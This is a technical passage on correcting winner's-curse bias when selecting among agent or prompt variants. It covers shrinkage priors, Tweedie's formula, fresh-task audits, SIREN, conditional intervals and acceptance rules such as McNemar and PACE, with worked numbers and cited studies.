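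For pass/fail results, the most convenient prior is a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is m = a / (a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m) / (a + b + 1). After x passes in n runs, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x, so

posterior mean = (a + x) / (a + b + n).

The effect is the same as adding a + b imaginary runs, a of them passes, to every variant's record.

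In the running example, true success rates have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Then a + b + 1 = 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² = 96, which gives a = 38 and b = 57. The variant that passed 36 of 60 runs has a posterior mean of (38 + 36) / (95 + 60), or 47.7%. A variant that passed 9 of 10 has a posterior mean of (38 + 9) / (95 + 10), or 44.8%. The correction ranks the first variant higher, even though its raw score is 60% and the second's is 90%.

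After n runs, a variant keeps a fraction n / (n + 95) of its distance from the average. This fraction is 39% after 60 runs and 10% after 10, matching the values of h in the earlier formula for how much of a lead is real. The posterior standard deviation is 4.0 points for the variant with 60 runs and 4.8 for the one with 10. Given these posteriors, the variant with 60 runs has only about a 68% chance of being better.

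### Estimating the prior from the search

In practice, nobody knows the prior. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the results of all the variants, then apply Bayes' theorem as if the estimate were exact.

The average score estimates the mean m. The spread of true success rates, s, takes more work because luck makes scores vary more than true rates do. If every variant attempts its own n tasks, then

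variance of the scores = s² × (1 − 1/n) + m(1 − m) / n.

In the example, the variance of the scores is about 64.6 squared percentage points, and the binomial noise m(1 − m)/n is 40. Subtracting 40 from the variance and dividing by 1 − 1/60 gives s² = 25, so the spread s is 5 percentage points.

This estimate is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is unreliable when there are few variants. A variance measured on K variants has a standard error of roughly √(2 / (K − 1)) times its value. With 80 variants, the estimate of s² is 25 with a standard error of about 10, so any spread between 2 and 7 points is plausible. With 10 variants, the standard error rises to about 31, and about one time in five the scores vary less than binomial noise alone would predict, which makes the estimate of s² negative. Setting it to zero gives every variant the same posterior mean, so the results no longer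 affect the ranking. More variants don't help much if each has very few runs; with 80 variants and 10 runs each, the standard error is about 46.

Hu and Tang ran into this problem with a loop that estimated the spread from its own history and used posterior means to decide which rewrites to accept. During development, the estimate of s² collapsed, and the loop accepted rewrites that had scored lower than the incumbent. They then added a rule that an accepted rewrite must also score higher than the incumbent. A search with few variants can instead take its prior from earlier searches with the same model and similar tasks.

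An error in the assumed spread can greatly change the winner's corrected score. The variant that passed 36 of 60 gets a posterior mean of 42.7% if the assumed spread is 2.5 points and 54.5% if it is 10 points.

When all variants attempt the same tasks, the right amount to subtract is half the variance of the difference between two variants on one task, divided by the number of tasks. If there are 60 tasks and any two variants disagree on a fifth of them, this amount is only about 17, so the scores have a variance of about 42. Subtracting the full binomial variance of 40 would leave a spread of little more than 1 point and remove nearly all the real differences. Hu and Tang found that the prior in their main study had subtracted too much noise for a similar reason, because the amount subtracted included the incumbent's error, which all the candidates share.

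The estimate should also include the variants that the search rejected. If an archive kept only the survivors' results, the estimated average would be too high, and every score would shrink toward it.

### Ranking by a low quantile

Another way to handle variants with few runs is to rank all variants by a low quantile of their posteriors instead of the mean. The first percentile, for example, is the value that a variant's true success rate exceeds with 99% probability. A variant with few runs has a wider posterior, so its first percentile lies further below its mean.

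It is tempting to combine this rule with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely and needs no estimating. But the uniform prior undoes most of the caution:

| | 36 of 60 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 90% |
| First percentile, uniform prior | 45% | 53% |
| First percentile, Beta(38, 57) prior | 38% | 34% |
| Posterior mean, Beta(38, 57) prior | 47.7% | 44.8% |

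With the uniform prior, the variant that passed 9 of 10 tasks still ranks first and supposedly has a 99% chance of a true success rate above 53%. With the prior that matches the example, that chance is about 5%. In nearly one in five searches where 80 variants attempt 10 tasks each, at least one variant passes nine or more.

A uniform prior is a strong assumption about the variants, because it gives their true success rates a standard deviation of 29 points. If variants really differed that much, a score of 90% would usually belong to an excellent variant, and the winner's curse would be small. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines makes the same point about flat priors in general. When a search selects on its results, a flat prior implies that the true values probably lie where selection does little harm.

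### Why the winner needs no second correction

If the prior is right, the posterior mean of 47.7% needs no separate correction for the variant having been the best of 80. Across thousands of searches like the example, the variants that passed exactly 36 of 60 runs would have true success rates averaging 47.7%. Whether one of them had the top score in its search would depend on how the other variants scored. If the prior is known and the variants are independent, those other scores contain no information about its true success rate. The variants that won with 36 passes would therefore also average 47.7%.

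García Rasines traces the general argument to the statistician Dawid, who pointed out in 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account. The posterior for a variant is therefore the same whether someone picked that variant beforehand or because it ranked first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short proof that choosing the variant with the highest posterior mean does better on average than choosing the top scorer if the two rules ever disagree. For any set of results, the variant with the highest posterior mean has an expected true rate at least as high as the top scorer's.

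When every variant has had the same number of runs, the two rules pick the same winner, and shrinkage corrects only the reported score. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses an identity to separate choosing a variant from estimating its score. The identity compares the winner's score with two true rates, the winner's own and the best option's. The first gap minus the second equals the loss from not choosing the best option. In the running example, the gaps average about 11.9 and 7.3 points, so the loss is about 4.6 points. Shrinkage removes the first gap from the reported score but doesn't change the loss. Berman and colleagues compared several other corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every goal. Picking the highest uncorrected average did best at avoiding the loss.

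Dawid's argument depends on a condition, which García Rasines explains with the example of a school where students take an exam and those with high enough grades go to university. Estimating each admitted student's ability requires no correction for selection beyond a good prior. Estimating the whole school's average ability from only the admitted students' grades does require a correction, because the school has a single average and the low grades are missing.

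In an agent search, testing many variants once each and estimating the winner's rate is like estimating the admitted students' abilities, whereas testing one variant five times and recording only the best score is like estimating the school's average. If a variant's true success rate is 40%, keeping only the best of five 60-run tests raises its average posterior mean from 40% to about 43%, an error avoided by using all 300 runs.

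Even with the right prior, the correction is accurate only on average. A variant whose true rate is 40% and that passes 36 of 60 tasks gets an estimate of 47.7%, which is 7.7 points too high. Estimates that are too low for some variants with higher true rates offset this error. In a simulation, García Rasines shows that 90% intervals can contain the true value 90% of the time overall but much less often for some true values after selection.

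### When the variants do not fit the prior

The argument fails if the prior is wrong, and agent searches can violate the simple model in several ways, such as when some variants break completely. Suppose that 4 of the 80 variants in the example solve nothing and the rest follow the usual bell curve. The average falls to 38%, but the estimated spread doubles from 5 points to 10. The variant that passed 36 of 60 then gets an estimate of 54% instead of 47.7%, although the broken variants are no evidence of how good the best ones are. Rewrites that failed catastrophically had a similar effect in Hu and Tang's experiments. Leaving obviously broken variants out when fitting the prior avoids most of the problem.

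Variants related by descent cause a different error. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that two earlier selection corrections, one of them empirical Bayes, assume independent estimates. But a child variant inherits most of its parent's code and probably much of its success rate. Suppose a parent has a well-measured rate of 50%, and its children's rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A child that passes 36 of 60 then has an expected rate of about 52%, whereas shrinking it toward the average of the whole search would give 47.7%. Some tree searches use ancestry more directly by pooling the results of a variant and all its descendants. Relatedness also makes the spread harder to estimate, since 80 variants from three or four families contain less information than 80 unrelated ones.

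A successful search also changes the population it samples from. Suppose the average true rate is 30% in the first half of a search and 50% in the second, with a spread of 5 points in each half. A single prior fitted to all the variants has a mean of 40% and a spread of about 11 points. With this prior, any variant that scores 45% on 60 runs gets an estimate of 43.8%, but the expected rate is about 36% for an early variant with that score and about 48% for a late one.

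Hu and Tang allowed for this by fitting one prior for the first generation and another for later generations. On the question-sorting task TREC, with their smallest model, the average effect under these priors was +5.6 points for a first rewrite and −9.4 for a later one. Later rewrites far outnumber first ones, so a single average would have been close to −9.4 and badly wrong for first rewrites.

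### Tweedie's formula

Bell curves and beta distributions fix the shape of the prior in advance, which is a problem if a few variants are much better than the rest. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a correction that does not require choosing a shape. The statistician Robbins first reported the formula in 1956. If a score y equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation e, then

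posterior mean = y + e² × (slope of log f at y),

where f is the density of the observed scores. Above the average, f usually falls as y rises, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. A steep fall means that many more variants lie below y than above it, which makes it likelier that a variant with score y is a weaker one that had good luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula gives the same answer as before. In the running example, the slope at 60% is −20/65 per point. Multiplying by a noise variance of 40 lowers the score by 12.3 points, to 47.7%.

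Efron's method estimates f without reconstructing the prior. It sorts the scores into equal-width bins, counts the scores in each, and fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts. García Rasines reproduces an example from Efron's paper in which 5,000 true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long upper tail, and the noise has standard deviation 1. For high scores in this example, the log density falls by almost exactly 1 per unit, so the formula turns a score of 7 into about 6. A correction based on a bell curve for the true values, with the same mean and spread, would shrink it to 4, far below the true values that usually produce such a score.

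García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, find Efron's evidence that the method corrects selection bias convincing, subject to the same condition as Dawid's argument. They also describe a result by James and Stein that supports shrinkage even without a prior. For three or more independent estimates with equal, normally distributed noise, James and Stein's form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the original estimates, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for one exceptional variant can still get worse.

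Geneticists use Tweedie's formula to correct the apparent effects of DNA variants, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains. Their studies have a very large number of estimates from across the genome, while a search with 80 agents has few. The formula needs the slope of f near the top score, where there may be only one or two agents. For a search of this size, a simple prior with a fixed shape is probably safer, unless earlier searches can supply more data.

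### Hybrid shrinkage in A/B tests

Technology companies face the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. The companies tend to launch the changes that did best, so the winner's curse inflates the effects they report. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction developed for tests at Meta that shrinks extreme results less than a bell-curve prior does.

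Their method first estimates a common prior variance, τ, from past experiments. It then gives each experiment its own prior variance,

v = (x² + τ) / 4,

where x is the measured effect, and keeps a fraction v / (v + e²) of that effect. Ordinary shrinkage removes more points from a larger effect, without limit. Hybrid shrinkage removes less and less once the effect is far above the noise, because v grows with x².

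In simulations where a few effects were extremely large, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, and hybrid shrinkage did better than both. When the bell-curve prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage did best. Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeats, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12% compared with no correction, and hybrid shrinkage reduced it by 21%. The intervals did not improve. In a shorter version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that the nominal 90% intervals had 91% to 92% coverage with all three methods.

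Whether hybrid shrinkage suits an agent search depends on how common real breakthroughs are. In the running example, x is the distance from the 40% average, τ is 25 and the noise variance is 40. With these settings, hybrid shrinkage never moves a score by more than about 6 points, and it gives the variant that scored 60% an estimate of 54.5%. If true rates follow a bell curve, that estimate is almost 7 points above the variant's expected rate. But if searches occasionally produce an agent that is truly 20 points better than the rest, ordinary shrinkage would remove most of that advantage from its estimate.

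### Shrinkage in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested the correction on the instruction-rewriting runs in which every candidate also had a held-out score. For each generation, they used only the search results up to that point to estimate what fraction of the winner's measured lead over that generation's average candidate was real. They then shrank the lead accordingly and compared it with the winner's lead on the held-out items.

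With 16 search items, the winners' real advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one, depending on the setting. Shrinkage brought the mean advantage to within 0.6 points of the held-out mean, compared with 5.0 points without it. The estimate for any single run was much less precise. The estimated real fraction, which lies between 0 and 1, had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 and tended to be too high where the candidates barely differed. The loops that produced these candidates had selected on 256 items, so the test did not include the errors that build up when a loop makes all its decisions on 16.

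A harder test used ordinary loops and asked how well they could report their total gain after 19 generations. Hu and Tang compared the gain on the search set, before and after shrinking each accepted change, with the gain on held-out items. The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, and all figures are in percentage points:

| Search items | Average error, unshrunk | Typical error, unshrunk | Average error, shrunk | Typical error, shrunk |
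|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | −0.7 | 7.6 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |

With 16 items, shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error, but a single report was still typically off by 10.7 points, more than the average real gain of 6.2 points. With 256 items, shrinkage made the reports slightly worse.

The average error with 16 items is small because large errors in opposite directions cancel. Under greedy acceptance, the average shrunk gain for a given model and task ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first accepted rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on sorting bank messages and solving school math problems.

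Shrinking scores toward the generation's average corrects only the differences between candidates, so it doesn't remove errors that all candidates share. If the search tasks make every candidate look 5 points better than it is, the average also rises by 5 points, and shrinking toward it leaves the error in place. A shared error can't be detected from the search results alone, so measuring it requires tasks from outside the search set.

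## Measuring the winner again on fresh tasks

A test on fresh tasks can reveal errors in the scores that all variants share, such as those from an easy search set. It also removes the winner's curse, as long as one variant is chosen before the test begins.

### What a single fresh test measures

The fresh tasks played no part in choosing the winner, so its score on them is unbiased. The winner in the running example scored 60% in the search, but its true success rate is 47%. On fresh tasks it will score 47% on average, with a standard error of 6.4 points for 60 tasks and 3.5 points for 200.

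The beta shrinkage formula can safely combine the old score with the new one, whereas averaging them would bring back part of the bias. If the variant passed 36 of 60 search tasks and then 94 of 200 fresh ones, its posterior mean under the Beta(38, 57) prior is (38 + 36 + 94) / (95 + 60 + 200), or 47.3%.

Testing the winner on fresh tasks takes far fewer runs than the search. Each task added to the search set requires 80 runs, one for each variant, while a held-out task requires one, or two if the starting variant also needs a score. At $350 for 60 runs, testing the winner on 200 fresh tasks costs about $1,200, compared with $28,000 for the search.

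Tasks can be scarcer than runs. If only 60 tasks exist and the search can use just 30 of them, the winner's expected true success rate falls from 47.6% to about 45.9%, and its score on the other 30 has a standard error of 9 points. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, a 1980s experiment in job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Choosing the best site from half the data lowered the chosen site's average effect on earnings by $514, or just over a quarter.

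Held-out tasks must also differ from the search tasks in content. Hu and Tang separated their items by ID number and later found that 12 held-out questions in TREC, the question-sorting task, had exact copies in the remaining pool. The duplicates affected at most two of the 600 held-out items in any run, and removing all 12 questions barely changed the results.

### Hu and Tang's audit set

Hu and Tang tried a small fresh test, which they call an audit, on their instruction-rewriting loops. After 19 generations, they scored the starting instruction and the current one on the same unused items and took the difference as the gain. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain in percentage points:

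| Source of the reported gain | Extra evaluations | 16 search items | 64 search items | 256 search items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit, 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit, 32 items | 64 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit, 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit, 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The audits' average error never exceeded 0.3 points, compared with 10.8 points for loops whose gain was measured on 16 search items. In those loops, an audit of 64 items cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using a tenth as many evaluations as the search. An audit of 16 items did no better than shrinkage, which needs no extra evaluations.

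An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain in these loops, 6.2 points. Some of that error comes from the other 300 held-out items that Hu and Tang used to judge the audits, but the audit items alone would produce an error of about 5.2 points. At this noise level, a test needs about 350 items to have 80% power to detect a gain of 6.2 points.

With 256 search items, the score the loop reported was more accurate than any of the audits. It was 1.8 points too high on average, but the audits' smaller samples added more error than that. The audit is still useful for checking bias, especially over many runs, because averaging removes its errors but not the winner's curse.

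### Re-testing several finalists

A developer might re-test the top five variants instead of only the winner, and report the best. This is a second selection, so it brings a second, smaller winner's curse. In the running example, the five highest scorers have true success rates averaging about 46%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If each runs on 200 fresh tasks, the best re-test score will average about 52.2%, and the variant that gets it will have a true rate averaging 49.5%.

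The reported score is then 2.7 points too high instead of 12. The re-test also leads to a better choice, since the original top scorer has an expected rate of only 47.6%. Running the new winner on a third set of tasks would remove the remaining bias.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, re-tested the finalists of a search over reward functions for a learning agent that had to find keys and open doors in a small grid world. Twelve numbers defined each candidate reward function, which gave the agent extra reward for four kinds of event, such as picking up an object or seeing a new view.

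Two methods proposed 120 candidates each. Random search ignored earlier scores, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, sampled more from regions where earlier candidates had scored well. A candidate's score was the agent's success rate averaged over the course of training, from three runs on each of two tasks. Metoyer then gave the top three from each method ten new runs per task, with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events in a run).

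| Method | Candidate | Search score | Re-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The search had ranked every CMA-ES finalist above every random-search finalist, and the re-test reversed that order. The winner's curse could explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but it should also lower the random-search finalists' scores, since they too were the best of 120. Metoyer points out that the re-test used different seeds for each method and that running on different types of processor added noise, but did not test either explanation.

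Shared luck may also have affected which candidates became finalists. All ten candidates in a CMA-ES generation used the same seeds, so a generation with favourable seeds could produce several high scorers. Candidates 92 and 94 came from the same generation.

Metoyer retrained candidates 113 and 57, the best re-tested candidate from each method, with 20 new seeds per task. Candidate 113's score barely changed, from 0.596 to 0.593, but candidate 57's fell from 0.632 to about 0.581. Picking the best of three equally good candidates would inflate a score like candidate 57's by about 0.02 on average. The drop was about 0.05, a little under two standard errors, so it is consistent with a second winner's curse but could also be ordinary noise.

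### Using the same held-out tasks again

The bias also returns when researchers reuse a held-out set to choose between agents. Suppose a researcher tests a search's final agent, changes the search settings, tests the next final agent on the same held-out tasks, and keeps whichever agent did better. The held-out tasks are then part of the search set. If ten rounds produced agents that all had a true success rate of 47%, the best score on 60 held-out tasks would be about 57%.

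Machine-learning competitions have this problem on a larger scale, because each team can submit many entries and see their scores on hidden data. Organisers often limit the number of entries or the number of digits they show. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a method with a mathematical guarantee. A team sees a new, rounded score only if its entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it sees its old best score again. With a margin of 2 points, the displayed score can change at most 50 times, however many entries the team submits, so the team learns little that would help it fit the hidden data.

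The guarantee covers only each team's best score so far. Blum and Hardt note that an earlier result rules out methods like theirs under a very similar definition of accuracy. They tested the Ladder on real entries from a Kaggle competition, where it gave useful scores.

The guarantee requires a lot of hidden data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed to keep the error below ε for a participant with M accounts grows roughly as M / ε³. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a single test of one variant. For an error of 5 points, 1 / ε³ is 8,000, before constants and logarithms. Agent benchmarks with a few hundred tasks fall far short of that, although showing fewer scores should still slow the overfitting.

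The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, is another way to restrict feedback from held-out data. It compares each training result with the held-out result. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. With only 60 held-out tasks, the standard error is already about 6 points, and this noise would add to it.

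### SIREN: scoring the selection procedure

Someone comparing two search methods may care more about how good an agent each method tends to produce than about a particular winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the average performance on fresh tasks of the agent that a search with a given budget returns. Estimating it directly would require running the whole search many times. The paper's method, SIREN, estimates something narrower from a single finished search.

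SIREN first freezes a shortlist of variants from the search. It then takes a separate pool of tasks that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves, ten times in the main experiments. In each split, one half gives every shortlisted variant a score s between 0 and 1, which determines its weight:

weight of variant k = exp(s_k / τ) / (sum of exp(s_j / τ) over the shortlist).

The other half provides new scores for the same variants. SIREN averages these scores using the weights, then averages the results over all splits. A task can influence the choice in one split and the evaluation in another, but never both in the same split.

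To get the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each task contributes to the final estimate, both through the evaluation scores and through its effect on the weights. It subtracts the average contribution from each task's contribution, multiplies each difference by a random number from a bell curve, and adds up the results. Repeating this 2,000 times shows roughly how much the estimate would vary with a new pool of tasks. This bootstrap does not rerun the search or any of the variants.

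The mathematical guarantee assumes a large pool of independent tasks, a fixed shortlist, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. The last condition rules out always choosing the top scorer. In simulations with two variants and 500 tasks, 95% intervals covered the target only 89.8% of the time when the rule was to take the top scorer and the variants were close in quality. Small changes in the scores could then switch the choice, and the bootstrap did not capture this variation. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

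The smooth weights also mean that SIREN estimates the performance of a rule that picks one shortlisted variant at random, using the weights as probabilities. The main experiments set τ to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. A variant that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the estimate is close to the average quality of the shortlist. A smaller τ favours the top scorer more strongly but brings back some of the instability near ties.

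Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran these experiments on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They used two methods to search for better prompts for eleven open-weight models, with 100 questions and four budgets. The separate pools had 1,251 and 1,101 questions, and the shortlists had six or ten variants. They compared each reported score with a reference value for the randomized rule. For each combination of subject and search method, the top scorer's result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, and SIREN's average estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

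Much of that gap arises because the top scorer can be better than a random pick from the shortlist, not because of the winner's curse. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget, the top scorer reached 32.4% on the whole pool. Choosing the top scorer on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other gave 32.3% on average, so the first figure was hardly inflated. SIREN's estimate of 21.3% would badly underrate the prompt a developer would use.

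Zhang, Xu and colleagues also checked each method against its own target on fresh data. Across 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and budget, the top scorer's result was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Each was right 165 times about whether tuning had helped. With over a thousand questions and at most ten variants, there was little winner's curse to correct.

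Selection bias can be much larger with longer searches and smaller task pools. In another simulation, all variants were equally good, but one system had 50 and the other had three. On 500 tasks, the systems' best scores were too high by 4.0 and 1.5 points respectively, and the system with 50 variants appeared better 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates for that system were within 0.3 points of the truth.

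Using SIREN on agents would be expensive, because every shortlisted variant has to run on the whole pool. Testing ten variants on 100 tasks takes 1,000 runs, which would cost nearly $6,000 at the earlier price. In simulations of that size, the 95% interval was about ±6.5 points.

### Correcting the winner's score without new tasks

When no fresh tasks are available, the other variants' scores can show how much luck might have raised the winner's score. Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that uses only these scores and, unlike shrinkage, needs no prior. A wrong prior can make intervals unreliable. They simulated choosing neighbourhoods by how well children from poorer families later did, and intervals based on a bell-curve prior contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region.

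Their correction starts from the fact that the winner must have scored above the runner-up. Suppose the winner scored x, the runner-up scored L, and the winner's score has normally distributed noise with standard error e. Among searches that this variant wins against the same rival scores, its score follows a bell curve cut off below L. If its true success rate is μ, the chance of a score no higher than x is

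F(μ) = [Φ((x − μ) / e) − Φ((L − μ) / e)] / [1 − Φ((L − μ) / e)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The corrected estimate is the μ for which F(μ) = 0.5, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The ends of the 95% interval are the values of μ for which F(μ) is 0.975 and 0.025.

For a winner that passed 36 of 60 tasks, with a standard error of 6.3 points, the result depends heavily on the runner-up:

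| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 59% | 43% to 72% |
| 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 54% | 15% to 71% |
| 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 45% | below 0% to 70% |

The ordinary interval for 36 passes is 48% to 72%. A runner-up six tasks behind hardly changes the estimate, but one that is a single task behind makes the interval almost useless. In the second case, the winner needed more than 58.3% and scored 60%. A variant with a true rate of 50% would often win this narrowly, but so would one with a true rate of 30% on the rare occasions when it won, so the score does little to distinguish between these rates. If the two variants tie, the formula gives no finite estimate.

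The top scores are normally close in a search with many similar variants. In the running example, the top two are about 3 points apart on average. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) cites a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that intervals of this kind have infinite expected length.

The intervals are so wide partly because they are conditional, which means they cover the truth 95% of the time among the searches won by this particular variant. An unconditional interval only has to cover the truth 95% of the time over all searches, whichever variant wins. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), which develops conditional intervals for several winners at once, stresses that an unconditional guarantee is not a guarantee about one particular set of winners.

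Andrews and colleagues recommend an unconditional method unless the stronger conditional guarantee is specifically needed. The simplest such method makes the intervals for all 80 variants wide enough to be correct at the same time, which extends the winner's interval by about 21.5 points in each direction. Their preferred hybrid uses a slightly wider version of that interval as an outer limit and applies the conditional calculation inside it. For the winner that finished one task ahead, the hybrid interval is about 35% to 70%. In their neighbourhood data, ordinary intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points in width, hybrid intervals 3.6, and conditional intervals 21.5.

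Correcting for the winner's curse makes almost no difference when one option is far ahead. In JOBSTART, the programme in San Jose raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 sites showed little effect. A later study tried to copy the programme at 12 new sites and found an average loss of $1,135. The corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone could not explain the failure to replicate, although they had to reconstruct the original standard errors from other published results.

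The method's assumptions fit agent searches less well than they fit job-training sites. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* points out that the hybrid method still assumes normally distributed errors, which is only roughly true of pass/fail scores from 10 or 20 tasks. The calculation above also assumes that the set of variants was fixed before scoring. In a loop, earlier scores on the same tasks influence which variants are created, and a comparison with the runner-up does not account for that.

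If the variant can still run and fresh tasks exist, a new test is usually the better option. In the example, sixty more runs cost about $350 and give an interval about 25 points wide, compared with 35 for the hybrid interval when the top scores are close.

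## Rules for accepting or rejecting a change

A fresh test can show how good the final variant is, but by then the search has made dozens of decisions, each based on far fewer tasks. Each decision uses an acceptance rule to determine whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The rules differ mainly in how large a lead the candidate needs. Requiring a larger lead keeps out more changes that scored well by luck, but it also rejects more real improvements.

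### Greedy acceptance

Greedy acceptance demands a lead of one task. If a change has no real effect, the candidate is as likely to score higher as lower, so the rule accepts it with probability

(1 − P(tie)) / 2,

where P(tie) is the chance that the two scores are equal. On 60 shared tasks of which a fifth are discordant, scores tie about 12% of the time, and greedy acceptance keeps a useless change about 44% of the time. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Measure First, Then Allocate*, found almost the same rate for agents that call external tools. Greedy acceptance kept 43.3% of 1,440 edits that had no effect.

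### The exact McNemar test

The McNemar test (1947) uses only the discordant tasks, those that exactly one of the two variants solves. If the variants are equally good, each discordant task is like a fair coin toss. When the candidate wins W of M discordant tasks, the p-value is the chance of getting at least W heads in M tosses. The usual rule accepts the candidate if this chance is 5% or less.

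In the earlier example where the candidate passed 27 of 60 tasks and the incumbent 21, the candidate won 9 of the 12 discordant tasks. The chance of nine or more heads in 12 fair coin tosses is 7.3%, so the test rejects the candidate despite its 10-point lead. Ten wins would have been enough. With five discordant tasks, the candidate must win them all, and with four or fewer it cannot be accepted.

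Tran and colleagues save some task runs by stopping once the remaining tasks can't change the decision. If a candidate has two wins and no losses with two tasks left, its best possible result is four wins out of four, which gives a p-value of 1/16, or 6.25%. That is above the 5% threshold, so they can reject the candidate immediately. Stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 5% would be a mistake, because it would give a useless change many chances to pass.

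### Select-then-confirm

When the proposer writes several candidates, select-then-confirm picks the one that scores best on half of the search set. It accepts that candidate only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.

Suppose that four candidates and the incumbent are all equally good, and that any two of them disagree on a fifth of 60 tasks. Greedy acceptance replaces the incumbent about three times in four, because it takes whichever candidate was luckiest. Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on 30 tasks and accepts it only if it wins again on the other 30, which happens at most 42% of the time. But because each step uses half as many tasks, this rule is more likely to pick the wrong candidate and to reject a good one.

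### PACE

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop at any moment without raising its error rate. It works like a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the next task. Ignore the task if both pass or both fail.
3. If only the candidate passes, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent passes, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

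A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins each discordant task with probability at most one half, so its average wealth never grows (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1). If its wealth reached 20 more than one time in 20, stopping there would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible. The chance of ever accepting such a candidate is therefore at most 5%, however many tasks the test uses (Ville's inequality).

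Reaching 20 takes eight straight wins, because 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If each of 16 tasks has a 20% chance of being discordant, the average number of discordant tasks is 3.2. Eight or more occur less than 1% of the time, and the candidate would still have to win nearly all of them. With so few tasks, PACE therefore rejects almost everything, including large improvements.

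On 60 shared tasks with 20% discordant, the chances of accepting a single candidate are roughly:

| Candidate's true difference (points) | Greedy | McNemar, 5% level | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0 | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| +5 | 77% | 14% | 6% |
| +15 | over 99% | 80% | 59% |

### What the guarantees leave out

The 5% limit applies when one candidate, fixed in advance, is tested on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang point out that most loops instead test the best of several candidates and reuse the same tasks in every generation. With four useless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is up to four times as high. Reused tasks were already used to choose the incumbent and may have influenced the candidate too, so results on them can no longer be treated as fair coin tosses.

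Even with fresh tasks, errors add up over a run. A loop that tests 50 useless changes at the 5% level may accept two or three of them. ZayxShawn says that PACE's guarantee covers each decision, not the whole run.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the whole run by dividing one error budget among all the tests. With a total budget of 5%, the k-th test may use

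0.05 / [k(k + 1)],

and these amounts never add up to more than 5%. But the bar rises quickly. The tenth test gets 0.045%, so a betting test like PACE would need a wealth of 2,200, or 19 straight wins. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent system with a similar shrinking budget, but offers no proof that the combined system is safe.

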